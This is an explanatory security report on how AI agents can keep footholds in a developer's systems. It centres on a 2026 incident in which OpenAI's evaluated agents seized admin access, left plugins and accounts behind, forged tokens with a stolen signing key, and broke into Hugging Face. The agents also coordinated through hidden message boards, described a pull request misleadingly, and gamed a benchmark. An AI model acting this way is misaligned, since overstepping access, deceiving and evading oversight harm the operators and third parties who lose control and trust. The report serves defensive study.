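# How an AI breach could become a lasting foothold in an AI developer's infrastructure, and which routes can be closed by design

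## What is a lasting foothold, and what does it need to survive?

In computer security, a foothold is anything an intruder leaves in a system that lets it regain access or run code again after defenders have stopped it. A spare account, a copied key, a scheduled job or an altered line of code can serve as one. Footholds make persistence possible, which means keeping access through restarts, credential changes and cleanup. Security engineers developed both ideas with human intruders in mind. AI developers now have to apply them when the intruder is a model they built themselves, running on their own machines.

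These companies use their models internally as agents, programs in which a language model picks and carries out actions over many steps, such as editing code or launching experiments. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, uses the term "rogue deployment" in its post *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* for any deployment of a model without the safety measures its developer normally applies. A thief who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run a rogue deployment on their own hardware. The model itself, an employee or an outside hacker could also start one inside the developer's datacenter.

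METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a nonprofit evaluation group's assessment of four leading developers, defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". An employee who knowingly runs a model with monitoring switched off has started a rogue deployment under Redwood Research's definition but not under METR's. METR's definition is more useful for questions of cleanup, because people can't clean up after a process they don't know about. In this report, a rogue internal deployment is therefore a set of AI agents running inside the developer's own systems without human knowledge or permission.

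In a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats persistent rogue internal deployments as a separate danger from transient ones, which end in less than a few days. A persistent deployment could be a complete copy of the model with its own accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) on which models train and run. It could also be a client program with specially privileged access to the company's existing model service. The client needs no accelerators of its own, only somewhere to run and a credential that the service still accepts. Because it doesn't need a copy of the weights either, a search for stray copies of the model would miss it. Redwood Research points out that a transient deployment can lead to a persistent one. Ten GPUs for an hour might allow thousands of unrestricted actions in sequence, and the agent could use them all to look for a way to persist.

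Breach, discovery and eviction are separate events. A breach occurs when an agent first gains access, or runs code, without permission. Discovery is when a person notices. Eviction is complete only when responders have removed every foothold the intruder could use to get back in. Responders can kill the offending process within minutes of discovery, but this removes only the part of the intruder that was running at the time. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents in one test run regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left behind. Between breach and discovery, the intruder can write wherever its access reaches, and any backup the company makes in that period may also contain the foothold.

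### What one job leaves behind

What a breach can leave behind depends on how a developer's machines are connected, which is easiest to see by following a single job. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether more mathematical text in the training data makes a small model better at programming. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a fairly full account of how the company runs such experiments, and a similar company would run this one roughly as follows.

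The researcher writes a configuration file that names the data, model size and training code, and commits it to the source repository, a shared store of code with its full history. Poolside, for example, keeps the inputs and configurations of every run in one repository. A build system turns source code into finished programs and packages each one with everything it needs to run in a container image. It publishes the images to an artifact registry, from which machines download software packages and images. After the job ends, the repository still holds the configuration, the build system still has its cached files and publishing credentials, and the registry will serve the same image to the next machine that requests it by name.

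Next the job reaches the control plane, the services that decide what runs where and who may change it. Poolside's researchers launch every job by registering a configuration there, and Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, runs the job across a cluster of machines. An orchestrator stores a description of what should be running, called the desired state, and continually works to make the cluster match it. The developers of Kubernetes call each stored object a "record of intent". If part of a running job dies, Poolside's scheduler restarts it, on the same machine if that machine is healthy. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar rule in Meta's research clusters. When a failed hardware check ends a job, the scheduler puts it back in the queue under the same job number, with no human involved.

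To read the training data, the job needs a credential from an identity service. This may be a token that expires after an hour, but the service keeps the accounts, permissions and keys that the token depends on. The accelerators load the model's weights into their memory, whose contents are among the few things here that disappear when the job stops. The job also saves the weights to storage at intervals as checkpoints, from which training can resume. Training runs for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. The team deleted older checkpoints over time but usually kept one every 5,000 steps as a milestone. A scheduled task copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, and a recovery command relaunched a run from the newest valid one. Almost every system involved also writes log entries, which remain for as long as the company chooses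 to keep them.

### State that outlives the process

Engineers build this durability on purpose. Kokolis and colleagues wanted a job's data and checkpoints to be "durable and decoupled from the lifetime of the particular job", because hardware fails routinely in a cluster with thousands of chips. An intruder can exploit this durability but also depends on it. A stopped process runs again only if something else starts it, using information that survived, such as an entry in the desired state, a startup file on a disk or an altered image in the registry. To get back in from elsewhere, the intruder must present a credential that some system still accepts.

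Defenders can therefore go through the stores one at a time and ask of each who may write to it, how long its contents last, and whether they could rebuild it from somewhere else. The answers differ between companies. For the imagined job they might look like this:

| Store | Who can usually write to it | How long the contents last | Source for a rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source repository | Researchers, engineers, coding agents | Indefinitely, with history | A protected copy from before the breach |
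| Build system | Platform engineers, and jobs that fill its caches | Until someone clears or replaces it | Source code and trusted tools |
| Artifact registry | The build system, and anyone with publishing rights | Until deletion | A fresh build from source |
| Orchestrator's desired state | Researchers, agents, automated services | Until deletion | Configurations in the repository |
| Identity service | Administrators, some automated services | Until expiry or revocation | Staff and service records, with newly issued keys |
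| Disks of individual machines | Jobs with enough privileges | Until someone wipes the machine | A clean system image |
| Checkpoints and weights | Training jobs | From days to indefinitely | A protected copy only |
| Logs | Nearly every system | The company's retention period | A second copy, if one exists |

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes symbolic artifacts, such as container images, training scripts and configurations, from trained artifacts, such as weights. This distinction explains why the entry for weights differs from its neighbours. People can read symbolic artifacts, compare versions, or produce them again from source. Reading the numbers in a weights file does not reveal how the model will behave, and running the same training twice does not give the same file bit for bit. A developer that doubts a container image can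 therefore build a new one and compare, but if it doubts its weights, it needs an older copy that the intruder could not have reached, or else has to train again and accept a somewhat different model.

How long an intruder's changes last depends on where they are stored. Meta's clusters ended every job after seven days at most, but users' home directories and software environments sat in separate storage with no such limit, and a later job could load whatever was in them. K2-Horizon's rotation might delete a tampered checkpoint without anyone noticing the tampering, unless the checkpoint was a milestone or the scheduled task had already copied it to Amazon.

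State in this sense includes data on disk, a second process running on another machine, a key that the intruder has copied to a server outside the company, and an employee whom an agent has talked into restarting it. An unpatched security hole is a separate problem, because an intruder can return through it without having left anything behind. Removing footholds does not prevent this.

Security teams already have a catalogue of the ways intruders use such state, called MITRE ATT&CK and maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. It sorts intruders' behaviour into tactics (what the intruder wants to achieve) and techniques (how the intruder does it). One of the tactics is persistence, which MITRE defines as the techniques that keep access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions".

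The entries fit the table fairly well. Several concern the identity service: creating an account, adding credentials to an existing one, or granting it extra roles in a container cluster. Many others involve making a machine run something when it starts, when a user logs in or when some event occurs. Others involve altering legitimate programs, including the software that manages containers on each machine. A good part of the list deals with Windows and macOS features that hardly matter on a training cluster, so a developer cannot assume it is covered just because it has worked through the list. The word "persistent" can also confuse readers because OpenAI uses it to describe a model that is diligent on long tasks, which is unrelated to what the model leaves in a system.

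### Search against rebuild

Once responders know of a breach, they can hunt for the footholds or throw away whatever might contain them. Hunting runs into some unfriendly arithmetic. Suppose the intruder left 10 footholds and responders have a 95% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance of finding all of them is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

so a search that looks excellent item by item still leaves something behind two times in five. With 20 footholds the chance of a clean sweep falls to about 36%, and with 50 to about 8%. To have a 95% chance of finding all ten, responders would need to find each with a probability of about 99.5%. Nor do they know that the number is ten. A team that has found nine has no way to tell from the count whether it has finished.

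The assumption that each foothold is found independently is convenient but probably false. If each keeps its 95% chance of being found but the chances are dependent, the probability of finding all ten can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It rises towards 95% when the footholds tend to be found or missed together, for example because all ten involve the same stolen account, so finding one soon leads to the rest. It falls towards 50% when responders almost never miss more than one, because the ten 5% chances of a miss then add up. A team with limited hours might come close to that if time spent on one system always reduces the time for another. An intruder could also move the probability towards 50% by leaving something conspicuous for responders to find.

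The average number of missed footholds is half of one in every case, but the misses cluster when detection depends on a shared source, such as one set of logs. If that source fails, nearly every foothold can be missed at once. Kokolis and colleagues rely on overlapping hardware checks at Meta, in the hope that one check will catch a fault that another misses. That works well for faulty chips, which do not adapt. But an intruder that can edit the records behind several checks gets past all of them at once, so the 95% figure is wrong in that case.

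Rebuilding avoids the multiplication. Responders wipe the affected machines and services and restore them from a known-good source, a copy of code, data or configuration that they can show the intruder could not have altered. This removes the footholds, however many there were and whether or not anyone found them, provided that the source is clean and the rebuild reaches every store the intruder could write to. If responders are 90% sure of both conditions, rebuilding beats the 60% search. If they are only 50% sure, the search is better, and rebuilding may reinstall the intruder's code on every machine. Responders now have to justify trusting the copy, rather than show that they found every foothold. They can check when the copy was made, who could write to it afterwards, and what evidence ties it to reviewed source code.

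In practice responders combine searching with rebuilding, because some stores are hard to rebuild and rebuilding can mean downtime. Meta's clusters ran at about 83% and 85% of capacity, and Kokolis and colleagues describe any downtime as a major event. Suppose responders rebuild the stores that hold eight of the ten footholds, with a 98% chance that the rebuild source is clean, and search for the other two, with a 95% chance of finding each. The chance of a full eviction is then 0.98 × 0.95^2, or about 88%. Rebuilding another store instead of searching it raises that chance, provided the source is clean. OpenAI's responders did both in July 2026, removing the footholds they knew of and starting a full rebuild of the compromised cluster.

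### When the intruder is the developer's own AI

Most of this would also apply to a human intruder, but an internal AI agent starts with much of the access that an outside hacker would have to gain without the company's permission. At Poolside, agents design and run experiments, monitor training and debug problems through the same control plane that researchers use, and they can look up the full history of earlier work. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic uses its strongest models, one of them unreleased, "heavily" inside the company for coding, agentic work and generating data.

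So for several rows of the table, the agents are allowed to write and do so routinely. An agent's foothold may be one commit among thousands, and its breach may have no clear start. The agent may also not need to steal the weights. Redwood Research notes that an agent doing AI development on a computer that holds its own weights could use the computing power it already has to run another, unmonitored copy of itself.

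A foothold could also be stored in a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that each new instance reads before each task and tends to follow. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that internal users can sometimes edit this prompt, and that some arrangements let AI systems call on other AI systems with very little human oversight. A malware scanner is not much help in checking the prompt for tampering, because the reviewer has to judge plain language.

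A developer may also run hundreds or thousands of instances of one model at a time, so stopping one instance or batch leaves others at work. METR (2026), investigating the OpenAI incident, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages. Instances can benefit from one another even without planning to. A human intruder normally has to remember where a spare key is, but an agent can leave a key, or a note about one, in a shared store where an unrelated instance with a similar task can later find and use it. The OpenAI agents that recovered the old key material ran on a different model from the one behind most of the incident. Besides checking that an intruder is gone, responders therefore have to remove the material that any other instance could pick up.

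*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the worst version of this as a "shadow population", meaning instances that keep running unseen after an organisation believes it has shut them down. The paper considers an open environment of many organisations, where no single party can enforce a shutdown. A single company is better placed because it owns the control plane, and Redwood Research observes that it can switch off the whole datacenter if it must, at great expense. METR judged that internal agents in early 2026 could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. Anthropic adds that many of its staff might notice unauthorised use of chips, because chips are so valuable, but that fewer would notice unusual traffic from a privileged client. It considers this chance of detection only a weak protection.

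## What did AI agents leave behind in OpenAI's systems in 2026?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing left notes, administrator accounts, plugins, keys and a counterfeit container image in the company's research systems. Some of them also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had launched all of these agents for approved training runs and evaluations, so they were not a rogue internal deployment in METR's sense. But nobody had approved most of what they did, and much of it stayed in place after they had finished.

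Nearly everything the agents left behind passed through a single artifact registry, JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents in sandboxes (isolated environments, mostly without internet access) could install software packages. Agents in many unrelated runs shared one credential for it, so it was one of the few places where an agent could write something that an agent in a different run might later read.

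### Notes for other agents

OpenAI's account of the incident starts on 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that relied on Google Drive files it couldn't reach. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but wrote a file to the registry in the process. OpenAI's table of events lists an earlier agent-written file, from 20 April, which it describes only as the earliest confirmed one. A backup from early May might therefore not be a known-good source.

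On 12 May another agent, missing a protein database file, guessed that some other agent might have it and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, agents exploring Artifactory found such notes and added their own. The shared credential already let them write there, so they didn't need to exploit any flaw. The notes grew into a message board where agents passed on requests and techniques. By 26 May, partly with information from the board, agents had got Artifactory to relay their requests to the internet. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this around the same time.

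An agent normally starts a run with no memory of earlier runs, but the board provided that memory. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. It reports that on 11 June OpenAI began training a new experimental model, which was meant to be unusually diligent and could reach Artifactory and the messages in it.

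Training may also have preserved part of what earlier agents had learned, as a habit in the model's weights that deleting files from Artifactory would not remove. OpenAI later found that agents probed infrastructure outside their task more and more often over one of the training runs behind this model. In some cases the probing had worked and earned a reward, which makes a model more likely to do the same again.

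### Administrator accounts and plugins

Agents left the first unmistakable footholds on 26 June, while taking a benchmark called ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent must attack a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most its models could do.

At 20:15 UTC, agents used a flaw in the way Artifactory renewed access tokens to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. By 20:37 they had created two administrator accounts, which, unlike most tokens, would last until someone deleted them. At 23:01 they downloaded a plugin, a script that adds functions to Artifactory, and by 29 June they were running commands through it. The plugin ran inside Artifactory, so it did not depend on the agent run that had installed it. Any later agent with administrator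 access and the right instructions could use it, and agents were sharing credentials and instructions on the board.

OpenAI had a chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

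This looks like a mistake in hindsight, although stopping the run would not have been enough. It would have ended the agents, perhaps before they first used the plugin, but left the plugin and both accounts for the next batch of agents to find. Responders had to look inside Artifactory to remove these, and they did not find the intrusion there until eight days later.

### The first cleanup

Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity made Artifactory unavailable, which prompted responders to investigate. During the recovery on 5 July, they found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories, the plugins and several changed settings. They opened a security incident, took the deployment offline, kept its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident.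 New workloads no longer received the shared credential, and OpenAI blocked the vulnerable token functions. According to Willison, OpenAI also deleted the messages.

The rebuild seems to have worked against the footholds that responders knew about. OpenAI describes no later use of the June accounts or plugins. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new instance failed at midday on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations the next day.

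At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, under 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent reached a public bug tracker on the internet. The agents needed even less time than that, because the evaluations had been running again for a day at most. They had found a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. By that afternoon they also had a new message board, where they wrote messages as the names of folders in one of Artifactory's caches. According to Willison, the interface they used needed no login.

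Rebuilding software that has unknown flaws reproduces those flaws in the clean copy. The number of flaws became clearer later in July, when Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, pointed to JFrog's release notes for a new version of Artifactory, which credited OpenAI with reporting eight separate vulnerabilities. Responders had dealt with the one they knew of. The agents got back out to the internet through an unpatched hole rather than a foothold, since they used no account or program from before the rebuild.

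The other problem was that OpenAI itself brought the intruder back when it launched the next batch of the same evaluation. A human hacker expelled on 6 July would have had to find a way back in. Many of the new agents ran on the research model that had trained while the first board and its internet access existed, and OpenAI mentions this history in describing how the agents came up with the new board. It's hard to say how much the history contributed, because the agents in May had invented the first board without it.

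OpenAI says its incident leaders were not aware of the board or the significance of the agents' communication on 5 and 6 July. Yet an internal team had seen activity on the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. The leaders therefore treated the rebuild as the repair of a compromised service, unaware that the agents could regroup as soon as they had somewhere to write.

### What outlasted each run

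METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides outside evidence about the second board. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out the investigation, drawing on the board's contents and about 1,300 agent transcripts. Between 8 and 13 July, the roughly 1,200 agents on the board sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers can use.

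The board let agents continue one another's projects. About ten hours after one agent started the board, a new agent with the same task arrived and chose a name that marked its connection to the first. The first agent gave it a dossier of research on cheating the test, and the new agent then directed hundreds of others. If a container reset, the agent inside lost its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. Some agents also set up automatic triggers that sent information about the scoring system to the board after the agents had stopped running. Killing an agent therefore did not stop everything it had set up, though these triggers were small and nothing suggests they lasted long.

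Other leftovers were more conventional, such as the access tokens that agents obtained from the rebuilt Artifactory on 9 July. These were valid for a year but did not give administrator rights. By then, searching for individual items would have been laborious, because the cache that held the main board contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of them were pieces of agents' messages or shared files. From an initial look at the remainder, METR judged that fewer than 5% came from ordinary use of the service.

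The leftover with the most dangerous design was a container image. Starting on 9 July, agents used another unknown flaw to make Artifactory store their own image under the name of a trusted one belonging to CyberGym, a related set of security tests. They did this so that OpenAI's systems would start the image as the agents' target, the program they were supposed to attack, giving them control of it from the outset. If OpenAI's infrastructure had created or restarted such a target, it could have requested the trusted name, received the substitute and run it automatically, without the agents having to regain access.

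OpenAI confirmed that the substitution in the cache succeeded, but found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run the image. METR saw agents load modified targets into the cache but never saw Artifactory serve one in place of the original. Some agents volunteered to crash their own targets to see whether Artifactory would then deliver the modified version, even though they would almost certainly fail their own task if it didn't.

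OpenAI's negative finding depends partly on records of what Artifactory served during a period when agents at times had administrator rights over it. The finding is still probably correct, because METR's transcripts, a largely separate source, support it up to 13 July. OpenAI's own account is the only source for the week after that.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. By the next afternoon agents were running code on Hugging Face's production servers. The company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the summary. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected to the two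 security benchmarks.

The agents left footholds here too. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, on 11 July they built self-restarting containers across eleven machines. They also enrolled a compromised machine in the company's private network. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's description of the last day as about "durability and cleanup". That day, the agents arranged for every new sandbox on an outside code-testing service, which they had been using as a base, to download their program again, so discarding the old sandboxes would not have been enough to remove it.

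When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had removed the footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, but it didn't yet know whose agents were involved. It also reported that its software supply chain (its container images and published packages) was clean. According to the later timeline, the evidence was that the images and packages matched their expected digests (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) and that a review of the source code found no unauthorised changes. The review was needed because the agents had gained write access to the code.

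One change came fairly close to reaching a release. On 13 July an agent modified a private Hugging Face repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the main version. METR found that the agent had described the change inaccurately, making it look harmless. The pull request was not merged, so review before merging kept the code out of Hugging Face's product. Review did not protect the test machines, because opening the pull request had already triggered the repository's automated tests, which ran the agent's code and sent a signal over the network.

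The clean result is Hugging Face's own, and noze notes that no outside forensic firm had confirmed the company's account when the timeline appeared. OpenAI's published list of what the agents left outside the company may also be incomplete. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found signs that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and tested the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI had disclosed one stolen credential from that day. The researchers who reviewed the evidence said the probing went further, though they saw no sign that it led to a breach. Outside researchers have also linked the agents to other sites, and OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had reported them.

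### Old keys, new agents

On 13 July, as the Hugging Face intrusion was ending, agents took over OpenAI's Artifactory a second time through a flaw in how it handled one type of package. They stole the key it used to sign administrator tokens. Anyone with that key can create new tokens that the service will accept as its own. OpenAI did not discover the theft at the time.

Six days later, agents in a separate evaluation found the stored key material in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. The same part of the cache held the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The agents decrypted the key, forged a token and used it to become administrators. They ran on a different model, which came from the family of OpenAI's next model, Astra, and had different post-training (the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour).

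OpenAI says these agents "did not need to maintain a persistent implant in the target", because they could generate new credentials at any time. The foothold was very hard to see because it consisted of a few inert files and Artifactory's continuing trust in the key, which a scan for strange programs or scheduled jobs would have missed. Replacing the key would have made the files useless, but responders didn't know anyone had taken it, so they had no reason to replace it.

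At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests in OpenAI's infrastructure. By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores credentials, including master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. By 15:59, they had full control of one of the underlying machines. Agents also gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster, created an Artifactory administrator account and set up cloud load balancers that opened a path from the internet into OpenAI's research environment. These load balancers belong to the company's cloud account, so wiping the cluster's machines may not remove them.

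Responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Most of the damage that OpenAI lists for the day happened in between. OpenAI's table of events also shows that at 17:11 someone deleted pods (groups of containers that Kubernetes starts together) and storage volumes that agents had created. OpenAI does not identify who did it. If the agents did, some of what they had left was gone before responders could examine it, and the published counts are too low.

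### The second cleanup

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods that the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that served as message boards, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised, then started fully rebuilding the affected cluster, its managed Kubernetes environment, the database and the storage. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from the research environment.

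Twenty-two accounts is a striking number two weeks after a rebuild. OpenAI gives creation times for only three agent-made administrator accounts in the whole incident, two on 26 June and one on 19 July, so at least 19 of the 22 have no published date. The agents may have made them all after the second takeover on 13 July, or some may have come from the old instance, if responders reused part of its data. The first explanation seems more likely, but the published record doesn't show which is correct, and defenders would draw different lessons about the first rebuild from each.

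This time OpenAI acted against the intruder as well as its footholds. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July so that no new batch could start. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all workloads on the research model's family and locked the weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) connected with the model. On 29 July staff found one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic, and shut it down too.

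Some of what the agents left behind was outside OpenAI's control. They had stored credentials and attack files in a stranger's account on a storage platform run by another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Responders preserved these as evidence and had the public copies removed. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files. When they contacted Hugging Face, its staff had already replaced two of those credentials, which led the companies to realise they were probably investigating the same incident.

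OpenAI's August report describes no return by the agents after 20 July. This is only limited evidence that the second cleanup worked, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model responsible for most of the incident, so the second rebuild has not been tested against it. The first rebuild was exposed to that model again within a couple of days and failed.

### Were the agents trying to survive?

OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to reward hacking, or earning credit for a task without doing it in the intended way. Hugging Face inferred from the outside that the agents were after solutions to the benchmark. METR agrees that they were trying to beat the test, but not that they were mainly after the answers. Within hours of starting the second board, they had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject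 a flag obtained by the wrong route. On METR's reading, they attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the scorer worked, and some tested ways of falsifying their transcripts for the same reason. METR had access to the agents' written reasoning, and its explanation also accounts for why agents that already had the answers kept going.

Several facts fit this better than they fit a wish to survive. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents have more time to wander, which must explain part of the difference, but a wish to survive would not obviously explain such a strong link with unsolved tasks. Agents also ran experiments that risked breaking their own runs to gather information for others. On 19 July, when they controlled a cluster and had hundreds of secrets available,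 agents went back to the evaluation and captured a flag, three minutes before responders began shutting it down.

The clearest cases of persistence are the ones with the least evidence. Almost all the transcripts that METR read date from 7 to 13 July, so they reveal little about the accounts and plugins of late June and nothing about the key recovery of 19 July. The account of motive in those cases comes from OpenAI itself. METR also had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and warns that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

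Reuters, as quoted by Pixel Envy, reported that an agent left notes "apparently for future versions of itself" on escaping OpenAI's internal constraints. The agent may have written them to help the next agent with an impossible task, as the agents on the board routinely did, or because it wanted its successors to be free. The description alone isn't enough to tell which.

An agent can leave a lasting foothold without valuing its own survival, because administrator access is useful for an unfinished task and still useful to the next agent with a similar one. The incident shows that persistence can be a by-product of trying to pass a test. It doesn't rule out that these models aim to survive, since nothing in it made them choose between finishing a task and staying in operation. OpenAI reports no attempt to copy weights out of the company or to prevent a shutdown, but it doesn't report warning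 any agent of a shutdown either.

In preliminary tests that OpenAI has since run on ExploitGym, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. So the break-ins depended heavily on the setting OpenAI had placed the models in. The tests measured only whether agents broke in. Nobody has yet publicly tested whether these models would try to keep their access if someone tried to take it away.

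## Why can stolen keys and extra accounts outlast a cleanup?

Killing processes, wiping disks and rebuilding machines do not revoke an account or key that another system still accepts. How hard such access is to remove depends largely on what record of it exists. The identity service lists an extra account. If an intruder copies a credential, the service lists the rightful owner but not the copy. An intruder with a stolen signing key can make up new identities as needed, and no list will contain them.

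### Extra accounts

An extra account is the easiest of these footholds to find and remove, because responders can check the full list of accounts against staff and service records and delete any that nobody can explain.

An unexplained account is harder to notice as the list of accounts grows. Many identities in a large company belong to programs rather than people, and their owners forget about them. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a progress report on the company's security overhaul, says that Microsoft has removed 1.4 million unused apps. AI agents will probably make the lists longer. Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* quotes Ryan Galluzzo, who leads identity work at the US standards agency NIST, on a possible "very large proliferation of non-human identities".

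Deleting an account may not end its access immediately. Many services issue a token, a kind of temporary pass, when an account logs in, and they may not check whether the account still exists until the token expires.

### Copied credentials and their lifetimes

When an intruder copies a credential, no new account appears and the owner's login still works. The copy can be on any computer, so responders can't be sure of deleting every copy. They have to change what the services accept so that the credential stops working. They often can't tell which secrets the intruder kept, so they have to replace every one it could have read. At OpenAI on 19 July, that meant replacing 956 secrets from a single service.

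Tokens reduce this work because they expire by themselves. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft of NIST guidance, describes the usual design. For example, when a training job needs to read data from a storage service, the identity service confirms the job's identity and writes a short statement containing its own name, the job's name, the service that should accept the token, and the times of issue and expiry. It then signs the whole statement with a private key.

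The storage service has the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them. It checks that the signature fits the statement, that the token comes from the right issuer and names the storage service as its audience, and that the token hasn't expired. If every check passes, the job gets its data. Engineers call this design stateless because the storage service doesn't confirm with the identity service that it issued the token. That makes the check fast, but it also makes a token hard to cancel before it expires. Galluzzo and Regenscheid warn that cutting off every token belonging to one user can be close to technically impossible in such a system.

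A token's expiry time therefore matters a great deal. The one-year tokens that agents obtained at OpenAI at 16:03 UTC on 9 July 2026 would work until the same time on 9 July 2027 unless someone revoked them. They had 354 days left when responders began the second cleanup in the early hours of 20 July. A one-hour token issued at the same moment would have expired at 17:03 on 9 July 2026. Wiping the machine that requested a token does not change when the token expires. But a token only works if a service accepts it, so the one-year tokens would have been of little use after OpenAI later removed Artifactory from the research environment.

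Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend limiting tokens to about one hour. But a training job may run for weeks with nobody present to log in again, so it needs a longer-lived way to renew its access, often a second credential called a refresh token. An intruder who copies the refresh token can keep getting new one-hour tokens. The short limit still helps responders because each renewal goes through the identity service, which can refuse it.

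### Stolen signing keys

Whoever holds the private signing key can write the statement too. The intruder can name a real administrator, or an invented one if the receiving service doesn't look the name up. The signature passes the check because the right key produced it. The identity service isn't involved, so the forgery doesn't appear in its account list or its record of issued tokens. Deleting accounts and changing passwords won't stop the intruder, who still has the key.

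Short token lifetimes don't help either, because an intruder with the signing key can sign a new token whenever the last one expires. The agents that recovered a copy of Artifactory's signing key used it about six days after its theft, long after a one-hour token would have expired. Deleting the cached copy might not have prevented this, since OpenAI found that the key had also gone to a site outside the company.

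In a stateless system, the access ends only when the company replaces the signing key. Once it publishes a new public key and withdraws the old one, every token signed with the old key fails, whether genuine or forged. Services that keep a local copy of the old public key must also discard it.

Long-lived tokens can spoil a routine replacement. If some genuine tokens last a year, the services must go on accepting the old public key for a year after its last use, or those tokens will stop working. During that year the intruder can forge new tokens and backdate them. So, if nobody notices the theft,

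longest remaining life of a stolen key = time until the next replacement + longest token lifetime

If a signing key is replaced monthly and its tokens last one hour, a stolen key can be used for at most 30 days and one hour. That limit rises to about 395 days if tokens last a year. Responders who know of the theft can withdraw the old key immediately, but genuine tokens signed with it will stop working.

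Replacing keys on a schedule works even if nobody notices a theft, though it may be too slow. The table gives the longest periods that Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend for using one signing key. The last column gives the chance that a scheduled replacement would fall within six days of a theft, assuming the theft is equally likely at any point in the cycle. Six days is the approximate gap at OpenAI.

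| Where the key is used | Longest recommended use | Chance of replacement within six days |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service, one key for many customers | 30 days | 20% |
| Cloud service, separate key for each customer | 3 months | About 7% |
| An organisation's own system | 1 year | About 2% |

OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, which most closely matches the last row. A company could follow the recommendation exactly and still have almost no protection against agents that return within a week. Weekly replacement would have raised the chance to about 86%.

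### The 2023 Microsoft intrusion

The best-documented case involving human attackers took place at Microsoft. The main account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a former US government panel of officials and outside experts that studied major incidents. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to the Chinese government, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The group logged in with tokens it had signed itself, using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

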